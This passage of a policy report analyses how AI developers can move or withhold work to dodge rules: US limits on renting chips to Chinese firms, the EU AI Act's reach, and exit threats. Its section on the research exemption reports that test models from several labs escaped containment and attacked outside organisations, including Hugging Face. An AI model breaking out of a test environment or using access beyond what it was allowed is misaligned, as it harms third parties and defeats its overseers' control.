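where F is the number of operations in the run, P is the total TPP and u is the share of the chips' maximum speed that the job achieves. Dividing by 16 turns TPP back into operations a second. The table assumes that u is 40 percent and that the run needs 10²⁵ operations, about the scale of the largest models of 2023. It also counts INF Tech's chips as B200s.

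| Computing | Total TPP | Compared with the threshold | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold | 12 million | 1 | about 13 months |
| INF Tech's 2,300 chips | 83 million | 7 times | 8 weeks |
| Tencent's 15,000 chips | 540 million | 45 times | 9 days |

A Chinese company can still rent enough computing power below the threshold to run a finished model for many users or train a small one, but not enough to train a large model in a reasonable time. The known deals were so far above the threshold that their operators could not claim the deals were borderline.

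A developer could try to stay under the threshold by renting 300 chips in each of ten data centres, but the rule adds together "linked data centres", which share resources over a network and operate as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to check whether the bureau might count them as one, and suggest that industry comment on how the counting works. Ten unconnected data centres with unrelated owners might each stay below the limit, but training one model across them would be slow because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

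Two other ways around the rule remain. The exception for recommender systems gives customers a reason to describe other jobs as recommender systems, and the operator may not be able to see what the software does. The rule also seems to leave out data centres in the United States, since it covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. If Tan is right that a sale to an American data centre operator is none of these, a Chinese developer could move its job from Johor to Virginia, though American agencies could watch it more easily there.

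#### Operators in other countries

The rule applies even to companies with no office in the United States. Suppose a Malaysian operator bought its chips lawfully for local customers and later leases them to a Chinese developer. If the lease takes the operator over the threshold, it needs an American licence for the new use, even if it wasn't a party to the original export. The rule also covers American chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value.

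Operators already serving Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat makes the rule easier to enforce than most extraterritorial rules. American officials don't need to enter a data centre in Johor to punish its owner if they can stop the owner from buying the next generation of chips. California has a weaker version of the same power over film companies, because they need its permit for their next production with a child.

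Governments that tolerate evasion face a similar threat. The Commerce Department says it will watch for them and may respond with import restrictions or stricter chip licensing. A country that tried to attract Chinese developers by ignoring the rule could therefore lose the chips they came for. This makes competing through lax enforcement much less attractive than it is for a state seeking film shoots, since no one can cut off the state's supply of cameras.

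Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data centre deals involving Chinese remote users "contestable". Most accounts, including Tan's, treated such rentals as legal, but an operator that relied on this view may now want legal advice about deals it made before November.

The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted until the White House forced it to publish. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied President Trump to keep the controls loose.

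### First effects in Malaysia

Malaysia could lose a lot of investment. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion). Not all of this investment depends on China, since American companies are the largest foreign investors in Malaysia and the rule largely exempts them from the new shipping licences.

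Lenders began to pull back before the rule appeared, in response to investigations and expected controls. On 13 November, bankers said they had halted about half of the financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia, according to Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). After the rule's release, shares in some Malaysian companies that build data centres fell sharply. MN Holdings fell as much as 19 percent during the day on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

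Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not fled. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian data centre project said that up to half of the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He explained that operators had reserved electricity, half of it for Chinese clients. Both men were guessing about deals that could still go ahead, and the rule was less than two weeks old.

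The Malaysian government has mostly cooperated with Washington. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to comply with the US rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also asked the United States to explain the licensing requirements and how they apply to services for third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). Four days before the rule came out, he had said Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Like New Mexico with "Kid Nation", Malaysia took an interest in the activity on its territory only after outsiders began asking about it.

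Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, had built data centres with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold computing power to Chinese technology companies. On 24 November the United States blacklisted it and six related companies over suspected chip diversion, and Malaysia prepared to tell its data centres not to host or serve them, as Tan Ai Leng (2026) reports in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*.

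### A rule about a rival's capability

The Chinese developers went to Malaysia and Singapore because they could legally use Nvidia's chips there, not because AI safety law was lax. Reports of their deals do not mention any difference in safety rules. Tencent went to Japan, a close American ally. A developer that trained its model in Johor and offered it to the public in China would still come under China's rules on generative AI, so training abroad would not free it from any safety duty at home.

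The American rule limits how much computing a Chinese company can get, whatever the company does with it. The Commerce Department's stated concern is that China could use advanced AI to develop weapons, spy or spread disinformation. Unlike California's limit on a child's working day, which protects the child, this rule is not about safety in the usual sense either. A Chinese developer that tests its models thoroughly needs the same licence as a careless one, while an American company can ship chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without showing that its models are safe. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party welcomed the rule as a way to protect "America's lead in the AI race".

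The case is poor evidence that developers would move to avoid a safety law, because the chip controls denied Chinese companies something they could hardly do without, whereas a safety test might only delay a developer by a few weeks. It is much better evidence that developers can move, since some of the world's largest shifted important training runs to other countries while keeping their headquarters, most of their staff and their customers at home.

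### Four years and one month

The gap lasted 1,504 days, from the first chip controls on 7 October 2022 to the new rule on 19 November 2026. If a large training run takes three months, a developer had time for 16 in a row. Operators with existing Chinese customers have another 90 days.

The government could have acted earlier. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set licensing rules for chips worldwide and took limited steps towards restricting cloud access. It was due to take effect that May, but the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement, which took 18 months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department and others had pushed for action for months while the Commerce Department stood in the way.

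The delay was about 19 months, counting from the reported increase in offshore training in April 2025. By then the bureau had held for 16 years that renting was not exporting, so officials did not need press reports to learn that the controls did not cover it.

The new rule can stop a future training run, but it does not affect the weights from earlier ones. Alibaba's Qwen models are free to download, and developers outside China have adopted them widely. If the Financial Times's sources are right, Alibaba trained some of these models on the rented chips, and downloaded copies will keep working after the leases end.

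## The EU's AI Act: rules tied to the market

The European Union's AI Act applies once a company offers its model in the EU, even if the company trains the model in Texas and runs it from Virginia. The Act therefore depends on developers wanting European customers, whereas the American chip rule is effective because they need Nvidia's chips.

The Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly, without member states having to pass their own versions. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has begun to apply in stages. It covers AI models, which are trained components, and AI systems, which are finished tools such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants.

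### Who the Act covers

Article 2 of the EU AI Act lists who must obey it. The table gives the entries that matter most for work done abroad.

| Who is covered | What connects them to the EU | Example |
|---|---|---|
| providers, who develop a system or model and offer it under their own name | they place it on the EU market, wherever they are based | a Californian company sells chatbot subscriptions in Spain |
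| deployers, who use a system in their work | they are in the EU | a Dutch bank uses an American fraud detector |
| providers and deployers of systems outside the EU | someone uses the system's output in the EU | an Indian contractor ranks job applicants for a German employer |

Without the rule on output, a company could avoid the Act by outsourcing. Suppose the German employer emails 2,000 applications to the contractor in India, whose AI system ranks them, and the contractor emails back a shortlist. Nobody has sold or run the system in the EU, but it has helped decide who gets an interview in Munich. The Act's Recital 22 describes a similar arrangement and gives preventing circumvention as a reason for covering it. Recitals, which state the reasons for an EU law at its start, guide courts but are not binding on their own.

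Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies where an AI system's output "is used in the Union", while recital 22 refers to output "intended to be used in the Union". If a consultant in Brazil writes an AI-generated report for a client in Chile, who forwards it to Madrid, the article's wording covers the consultant but the recital's does not. A court might well prefer the recital, since the consultant could not have known where the report would end up.

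The rule on output applies only to AI systems. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, apply when a provider places the model on the EU market.

### Placing a model on the market

Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, as part of a business, whether or not anyone pays. The law firm Freshfields lists examples from the Commission, including offering it as a download from a public repository, as a cloud service, as a copy on a customer's own machines, or through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers.

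The AI Act covers hosted services as well as downloads. This makes it broader than the British import rule that Getty relied on against Stability AI, which did not cover a website running the model on servers abroad.

A developer that trains in Texas, keeps the weights in Virginia and sells API access to a firm in Lyon has therefore placed its model on the EU market. Moving the training to Malaysia would not change that. The developer would still have to comply and wait, so C and D would both be zero in the inequality for the decision to move, and the developer would also have to pay for the move.

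### Duties on general-purpose models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act's duties for these models. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission's *General FAQ* says a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

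The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning they could do serious harm across the EU because of their capabilities or reach. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total.

| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | yes | no | yes |
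| Information for companies that build on the model | yes | no | yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is elsewhere | yes | no | yes |
| Copyright policy | yes | yes | yes |
| Public summary of the training data | yes | yes | yes |
| Safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | no | no | yes, even if open-source |

A common rule of thumb for the number of operations is

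F = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it needs 1.08 × 10²⁵ and falls into the strictest tier.

Leading developers passed this threshold long ago, and Tencent's rented chips could reach it in about nine days.

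A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is less capable than meeting the threshold would imply, but the duties continue unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also apply the duties to a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced models, so a developer can't be sure of avoiding the duties by training more efficiently.

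Companies that adapt someone else's model usually avoid these duties. Under the guidelines, they become providers of a new model only if the adaptation uses more than a third as much computing as the original training.

### Copyright policies for training done abroad

EU copyright law lets companies copy works to analyse them, including for commercial purposes, unless the owner has reserved the right. A photographer can reserve it with a machine-readable notice on a website. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by finding and respecting these notices.

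Recital 106 applies the Act's copyright duty to providers even if the copying to train their models took place outside the EU, so that no provider gains an advantage in the European market by using lower copyright standards elsewhere. Getty wanted a similar result from its London case against Stability.

The recital gives a photographer less than Getty was seeking. The Act requires AI providers to have a copyright policy, not a licence, and the Commission enforces that requirement, so a photographer cannot use it to sue for copyright infringement. It is also unsettled whether the requirement can cover copying outside the EU. The binding text requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, but that law normally covers only copying within the EU. A provider could argue that copying in Texas does not infringe EU copyright and that a recital cannot change this. The Commission could answer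 that the policy is a condition of selling in the EU, much as toy importers must meet European safety standards.

### The amendments of July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the package that Parliament voted for in June, amended the Act and loosened some rules. It took effect on 27 July. The main duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk systems in products that other EU safety laws cover, they start on 2 August 2028. The employer who outsources hiring to India therefore gains little for now, because those duties do not yet apply in Germany either.

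The amendments did not narrow the Act's territorial reach. The three paragraphs they changed in Article 2 deal with overlaps between the Act and other product safety and privacy laws. The rules on foreign providers, output used in the EU and research stayed the same, as did the duties on general-purpose models and the fines for breaking them.

The package also tightened some rules. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent. It gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For those systems, officials can inspect business premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover.

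Those inspections cover only premises in the EU. A developer with no European office can therefore keep inspectors away from its servers, but the Commission can still restrict its sales.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

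The Commission can now evaluate models and restrict their access to the European market, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives a higher maximum of 7 percent or €35 million for practices that the Act prohibits.

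The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The July amendments require the EU to give the office adequate resources but do not set a number.

Developers can meet their duties by following a voluntary code of practice, the Commission's preferred method. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Meta declined, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Providers that don't sign must show that they meet the same duties in another way.

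### Complying, leaving or defying the law

Suppose a provider has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, including €2 billion from the EU. The maximum fine, at 3 percent of worldwide turnover, would be €300 million. Suppose also that the provider keeps 40 percent of its EU sales as profit after the cost of serving those customers, and that complying with the Act costs €50 million a year.

| Choice | Profit from EU sales | Compliance or fine | Left after one year |
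|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | €800 million | €50 million | €750 million |
| Withdraw from the EU | none | none | none |
| Defy the Act, without being caught | €800 million | none | €800 million |
| Defy the Act and pay the maximum fine | €800 million | €300 million | €500 million |
| Defy it, pay the fine and lose six months of sales | €400 million | €300 million | €100 million |

Leaving the European market is the worst choice, worse even than paying the maximum fine. A developer that dislikes the Act and earns this much in Europe may threaten to leave, but it would lose €750 million a year if it did.

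Defiance is more tempting. If the fine is the only risk, ignoring the Act pays when

p × €300 million < €50 million

where p is the probability of the fine. The developer gains on average if p is below about 17 percent, which is possible with such a small enforcement team. If officials would also block its sales for six months, it would lose €700 million when caught, and defiance would pay only if p were below about 7 percent. The power to restrict sales therefore matters more to this company than the fine.

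A developer with few European customers, by contrast, could do better by leaving the EU than by complying. If only 1 percent of the €10 billion turnover came from the EU, its profit there would be €40 million, less than the €50 million it would spend on compliance. On these figures, leaving beats complying when the EU share of turnover is below 1.25 percent. The maximum fine would still be €300 million, because it depends on worldwide turnover, so defying the Act would beat leaving only if the chance of the fine were below about 13 percent.

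A company can also delay a single product. If a new model would earn €160 million a year in Europe, delaying it for six months would cost €80 million. The delay makes sense if the company needs those six months to fix a legal problem and launching immediately would carry more than about a 27 percent chance of the maximum fine.

### Products that companies withheld or delayed

Technology companies have withheld AI products from the EU several times. The best-known cases predate the Act's duties on general-purpose models and concerned privacy or competition law.

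| Product | What the company did | Law at issue | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | left the EU out when it opened the service to about 180 countries in May 2023 | privacy | launched in the EU in July 2023 |
| Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features | said in June 2024 that EU users would have to wait | competition | came to iPhones in the EU in spring 2025 |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text | said in July 2024 that it would not release them in the EU | mainly privacy | released them elsewhere, with licences that excluded the EU |

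Apple delayed Apple Intelligence on European iPhones and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires it to let other companies' products work with its devices. Apple argued that complying could compromise its users' privacy and security. Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on Macs in October 2024, months before it reached their iPhones. This supports Apple's explanation, because the competition rules covered its phone and tablet software but not its Mac software. It does not show that the law required a delay, since Apple may also have wanted to put pressure on the European Commission.

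Meta publicly blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Its main concern was whether EU privacy law let it train models on Europeans' posts, which it had paused doing in June 2024 at the request of Ireland's privacy regulator. Meta still planned to release the multimodal models in Britain, where the privacy law was almost the same, so it was probably reacting to how regulators applied the law as well as to the law's wording.

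Meta began training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025, after a German court refused to stop it. But the licence for its Llama 4 models, released the month before, still denied European users the rights it gave others. A company may therefore keep a product out of Europe even after a dispute with a regulator ends.

These delays are weak evidence of how companies will respond to the AI Act, because other laws caused them. But they show that a large developer will give up or postpone some European business to reduce its legal risk. The developers only had to decide where to offer the product, and did not need to move their offices or training.

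### Models that stay inside the company

A developer could also keep its most capable model for its own staff. The European Commission accepts that using an ordinary model internally does not place it on the market if that use is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) excludes models with systemic risk from this exception, and those are the models a developer would have most reason to keep to itself.

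The Act still requires some connection between the model and the EU. It probably doesn't cover an unreleased model that an American developer's engineers use only in San Francisco. The developer hasn't offered the model to anyone in Europe, and the Act's rules on putting a system into service for a company's own use apply to use in the EU.

The law is less clear if those engineers use the model to write software for a chatbot that Europeans buy. Under the Commission's FAQ, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product to others. Using the model to write most of the chatbot's code might qualify. The developer could argue that human programmers could have written the code, or that Europeans receive only the chatbot.

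A developer that keeps a model in-house gives up the money it could earn by selling access. But the developer may profit from using the model to build the next one, and its competitors and the public may know little about what the model can do.

### Downloads that a licence forbids

Meta's licence for its multimodal models denies a programmer in Berlin the legal right to use them, but it relies on people obeying it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can upload another copy, and the programmer can download that copy in minutes and run it.

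A developer that publishes a model without excluding Europe clearly places it on the EU market. If the licence excludes the EU, the developer can argue that it never offered the model there. Under the Commission's guidelines, this argument largely holds where the exclusion is clear. In that case, a company that builds the model into a product for the European market counts as the model's provider.

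In principle, this rule closes the gap for commercial products. A Spanish start-up that ignored the licence and sold a service based on the model would take on the provider's duties, but it might be unable to fulfil them because it would not know how the developer had trained the model. The rule does little about a person who runs the model at home or a criminal who uses it for fraud, since neither is likely to carry out a provider's duties, such as preparing technical documentation.

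Excluding Europeans through a licence costs the developer much less than withdrawing a paid service. If the weights are free, the lost sales (S in the inequality for the decision to move) may be close to zero. The developer still loses European companies that might have built on its model and strengthened its position against competitors. It probably also loses the Act's open-source exemptions, because a licence that bars Europeans is hard to describe as free and open.

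Recalls are also less effective for published weights. The Commission can order the provider of a faulty hosted model to switch off European access, but no provider can take back copies that people have already downloaded.

### The research exemption and the escaped agents

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. The exemption lets developers experiment without preparing the documents they would need for a product. However, a company might also cause harm with an unreleased model and have no obligations under the Act.

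That became a practical problem in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. These models were acting as agents, which means they used computers to carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. In September Google reported that one of its Gemini models had also accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, as Soares (2026) recounts in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

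OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but officials found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Constantin also cites speeches by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, who said the AI Office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

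On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Officials also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

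#### Do the tests fall under the Act?

Some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts these tests outside the Commission's authority. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing on the market. On this view, a model that a company is still testing is not yet a product, even if it has hacked a real business.

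The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". That limit might help the Commission, because an agent that breaks into another company's computers has reached the real world. But the Act uses the phrase for trials that a developer runs outside the laboratory to see how a system performs. OpenAI and Anthropic meant their tests to stay contained, so they could say that an escape is an accident in a laboratory test.

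The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of training. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

That reading fits the purpose of the duties, because a provider can't prevent an escape by assessing the risk only after release. The reading is harder to reconcile with an exemption for all testing before a model reaches the market. A possible compromise would apply the duties to the whole development of any model the company later sells in the EU. A model the company never released there would then stay outside the Act, however much damage it did in testing.

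The answer may depend on which models escaped. If Europeans could already buy access to a model when the company tested it, the exemption for work before release would not apply. The company could argue that it had tested an altered version, and the Commission would have to decide whether the changes made that version a different model.

Soares writes that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report about a test in May, in which escaped models interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. If the Act required that report, the Commission must believe that at least some of the Act's duties cover tests, though a court might disagree.

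Uber made a similar argument about its unfinished cars in San Francisco, and California has since changed its definition to rule that out. EU lawmakers could likewise narrow the research exemption for models with systemic risk, but they did not change it when they amended the Act in July, the month OpenAI disclosed its breach.

Even if the Commission wins the legal argument, its strongest power, ordering a model off the European market, may not work in these cases. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can say they have shut a model down and are using a different one. Such an order would also do little about a model that had never been on the market. Pandit suggested that regulators clarify what safeguards they can require, possibly including limits on internet access until a provider has fixed the problem. These safeguards would have to apply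 in the developer's laboratory, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is mostly in the United States.

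## AI companies that leave or threaten to leave

Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's chief executive spoke of leaving the European Union, the company warned that a safety bill would drive engineers out of California, and a newspaper reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving the state. OpenAI still operates in both places. But even a company that stays can gain from threatening to leave if lawmakers make concessions to keep it.

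Lawmakers who care only about the economy would give way when

q × L > B

where q is the chance that the company really leaves, L is what the state would lose, and B is what the rule is worth to the state. A probable bluff can therefore still work if the company is large enough. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI credits the company with more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits for the state. If officials saw a 5 percent chance of losing all of that, the expected loss would be $50 million a year.

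### Altman in Europe, 2023

On 24 May 2023, during a tour of Europe, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman criticised the draft AI Act as "overregulating". According to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023), he said OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operations" in Europe if it couldn't. He also said he had heard the draft would be "pulled back".

Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, replied the next day that there was "no point in attempting blackmail". SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Dragos Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the bill, saw no "dilution happening anytime soon". On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave".

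Altman had spoken only of what would happen if OpenAI could not comply, not of refusing to. Leaving would also have been expensive. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* counts EU countries among the company's top markets for subscribers.

Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported from documents that OpenAI had also lobbied privately to weaken the Act while publicly calling for stronger rules. It is hard to tell what Altman's remark added to that lobbying. The final Act still placed duties on companies that make general-purpose models, and in July 2025 OpenAI announced that it intended to sign the code of practice. A year later, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) described how the company had changed its safety work in line with the Act.

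### Predictions of flight from California, 2024

The next dispute concerned California state senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047. It covered models that cost at least $100 million to train and used more computing power than any known model at the time. Developers would have had to be able to shut such a model down and give "reasonable assurance" that it would not cause a catastrophe, such as $500 million in damage.

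OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state", but did not say that OpenAI itself would leave. Two weeks earlier, Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from Silicon Valley, had warned in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California". She cited Meta, which had just withheld its multimodal models from the EU.

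Incorporating elsewhere would have achieved little because the bill did not depend on where a company was registered. OpenAI already came under Delaware's corporate law while working in San Francisco. According to Fortune (2024), Wiener called the prediction that companies would leave a "tired argument" because the bill would still apply to companies that served Californians from another state. Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, thought an exodus unlikely for the same reason.

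Withholding models from California would have worked better than relocating, but developers would have lost that market. Meta's decision in Europe was a precedent for withholding models, not for relocating.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, called the veto a setback for oversight of companies whose decisions affect public safety. Newsom's main stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. He may also have worried about losing the industry, but the companies had made several other arguments against the bill, including that Congress should regulate AI instead of the states.

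After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on the most advanced models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Wiener's next bill, Senate Bill 53, became law on 29 September 2025. It is much milder than the first bill and mainly requires developers to publish their own safety plans and follow them. The companies that opposed the first bill gained a year and a lighter law without moving, much as film producers gained an extra hour with child performers in 1986.

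### OpenAI's headquarters, 2025

In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a "last ditch" option. Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025) relays the company's reply that it was "proud to be a California-based company" and had no plans to leave. The reply does not contradict the report, because executives can discuss an option without planning to take it.

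The dispute was about charity law, not AI safety. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the company wanted to create a new for-profit corporation. Investors had made this a condition of $19 billion in funding, according to The Decoder. A group of foundations, nonprofits and labour unions wanted California to block the plan.

Moving its headquarters out of California might not have freed OpenAI from the attorney general's supervision. The memorandum cites a state law that lets the attorney general supervise charities based elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI would have had to move its assets out too, and the attorney general could have gone to court before it finished.

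OpenAI and the attorney general settled on 27 October, four weeks after SB 53 became law. The attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring, so OpenAI, like the producers of "Baywatch", got its main request by staying and bargaining. OpenAI agreed to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the new corporation in California, subject to their directors' legal duties, and to give 21 days' written notice before moving either. The notice gives the state time to respond but no veto. OpenAI also confirmed that its safety committee could halt the release of a model.

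Companies can also threaten to leave when they want government support. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, writes that OpenAI threatened to relocate if the US government did not give it enough support. The institute cites a December 2024 Politico article.

### OpenAI's warning to Britain

OpenAI made a subtler argument in April 2025, when the British government was consulting on its proposed opt-out rule for training on copyright works. In *Our response to the UK’s copyright consultation* (2025), OpenAI told Parliament that "laws are set by nations but technologies are borderless". It was implicitly warning of regulatory arbitrage, in which developers who found British law too strict could train their models in another country.

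OpenAI rejected Britain's proposed copyright opt-out as "unworkable", according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. In its submission, OpenAI argued that if owners could reserve their rights collectively and easily, most copyrighted data might become unavailable, and only the richest companies could then obtain enough of it. Yet three months later OpenAI said it would sign the code for the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to respect owners' opt-outs. The company may have objected mainly to how easy opting out would be in Britain.

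This warning was more credible than Altman's remark about Europe because a developer could train abroad and still serve British customers, as in the Getty case. It would not need to threaten to leave, and a British minister might never learn that a training run had moved abroad.

### What connects a developer to SB 53

Whether SB 53 covers a company does not depend on where it has its headquarters. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Tencent's 15,000 rented chips would take about three months to perform that many operations. California's threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

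Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A large frontier developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The revenue of affiliated companies counts toward that threshold, so a developer cannot avoid the stricter duties by dividing its business among them.

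The definition doesn't mention where a model is trained or whether its developer does business in California. Read literally, it would cover a developer in Shanghai that had never had a Californian customer. A court would almost certainly require some connection to the state, because American courts generally presume that a state's laws don't apply outside its borders. Serving Californians would probably be enough. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a Californian ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, including pigs raised in other states. A developer could answer that the pork law regulates sales, while SB 53 regulates the company.

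| What the developer does | Probable effect on its duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| moves its headquarters to Texas but still serves Californians | none |
| trains its models in Texas | none |
| moves its risk staff to Texas | the publishing duties continue, but the staff may find it harder to use the law's protection for whistleblowers |
| keeps a new model for its own use | no release report, but a large developer must still send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks |
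| leaves the state and stops serving Californians | the definition still fits, but a court would probably find too little connection |

SB 53's duty on internal use goes further than the EU's AI Act, which probably does not cover a model that an American developer uses only within the United States. Under SB 53, a large developer that still offered Californians an older model would also have to report on the risks of its newer, unreleased model.

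Leaving California would therefore be a poor way to escape the law. *California SB 53* (2025) sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. If a developer moved 3,000 employees to Texas at a hypothetical $50,000 each, the move would cost $150 million, equal to 150 maximum penalties, and the developer would still have to comply. A company that cared only about money would break the law rather than move, so SB 53's weakness is the size of its penalties more than its territorial reach.

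### Josephson's 2022 estimates

Companies that stay in the Californian market may also produce a California effect. Three years before SB 53, Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* used Anu Bradford's five conditions for the Brussels effect to estimate how likely this was for three kinds of rule.

| Rule | Chance of a California effect | Josephson's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
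| safety features for any model trained on Californians' personal data | about 80 percent | developers can't find and remove Californians' data, and training a second model without it would be expensive |
| safety features for any model above a computing threshold | about 20 percent | the public showed little interest in such a rule, and developers could offer a smaller or less-trained model instead |
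| rules based on risk, like the EU's | about 80 percent | the reasons for expecting a Brussels effect also apply to California, and the two markets would reinforce each other |

Josephson did not think developers could escape any of these rules by moving. A model trained in London on text from the internet would contain Californians' data just as one trained in San Francisco would. The computing rule scored badly because a developer could cheaply make a separate version late in training by saving a copy of the model before it crossed the threshold.

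Some of his evidence on data rules was thin. He wrote that California's privacy law had already spread this way, but admitted in a footnote that he had found no formal analysis. He had only noticed that American websites began letting him refuse cookies about the time the law took effect.

California then chose a computing threshold, the type of rule he thought least likely to spread. The lack of political will he saw in 2022 did not last, and the state Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none. His other objection applies less to SB 53, because it requires published documents instead of safety features in the model. Once a developer has put its safety plan online for California, people in Ohio can read it too. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025, which makes it a less attractive destination for developers that want to avoid such duties.

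### Could a leading developer leave the United States?

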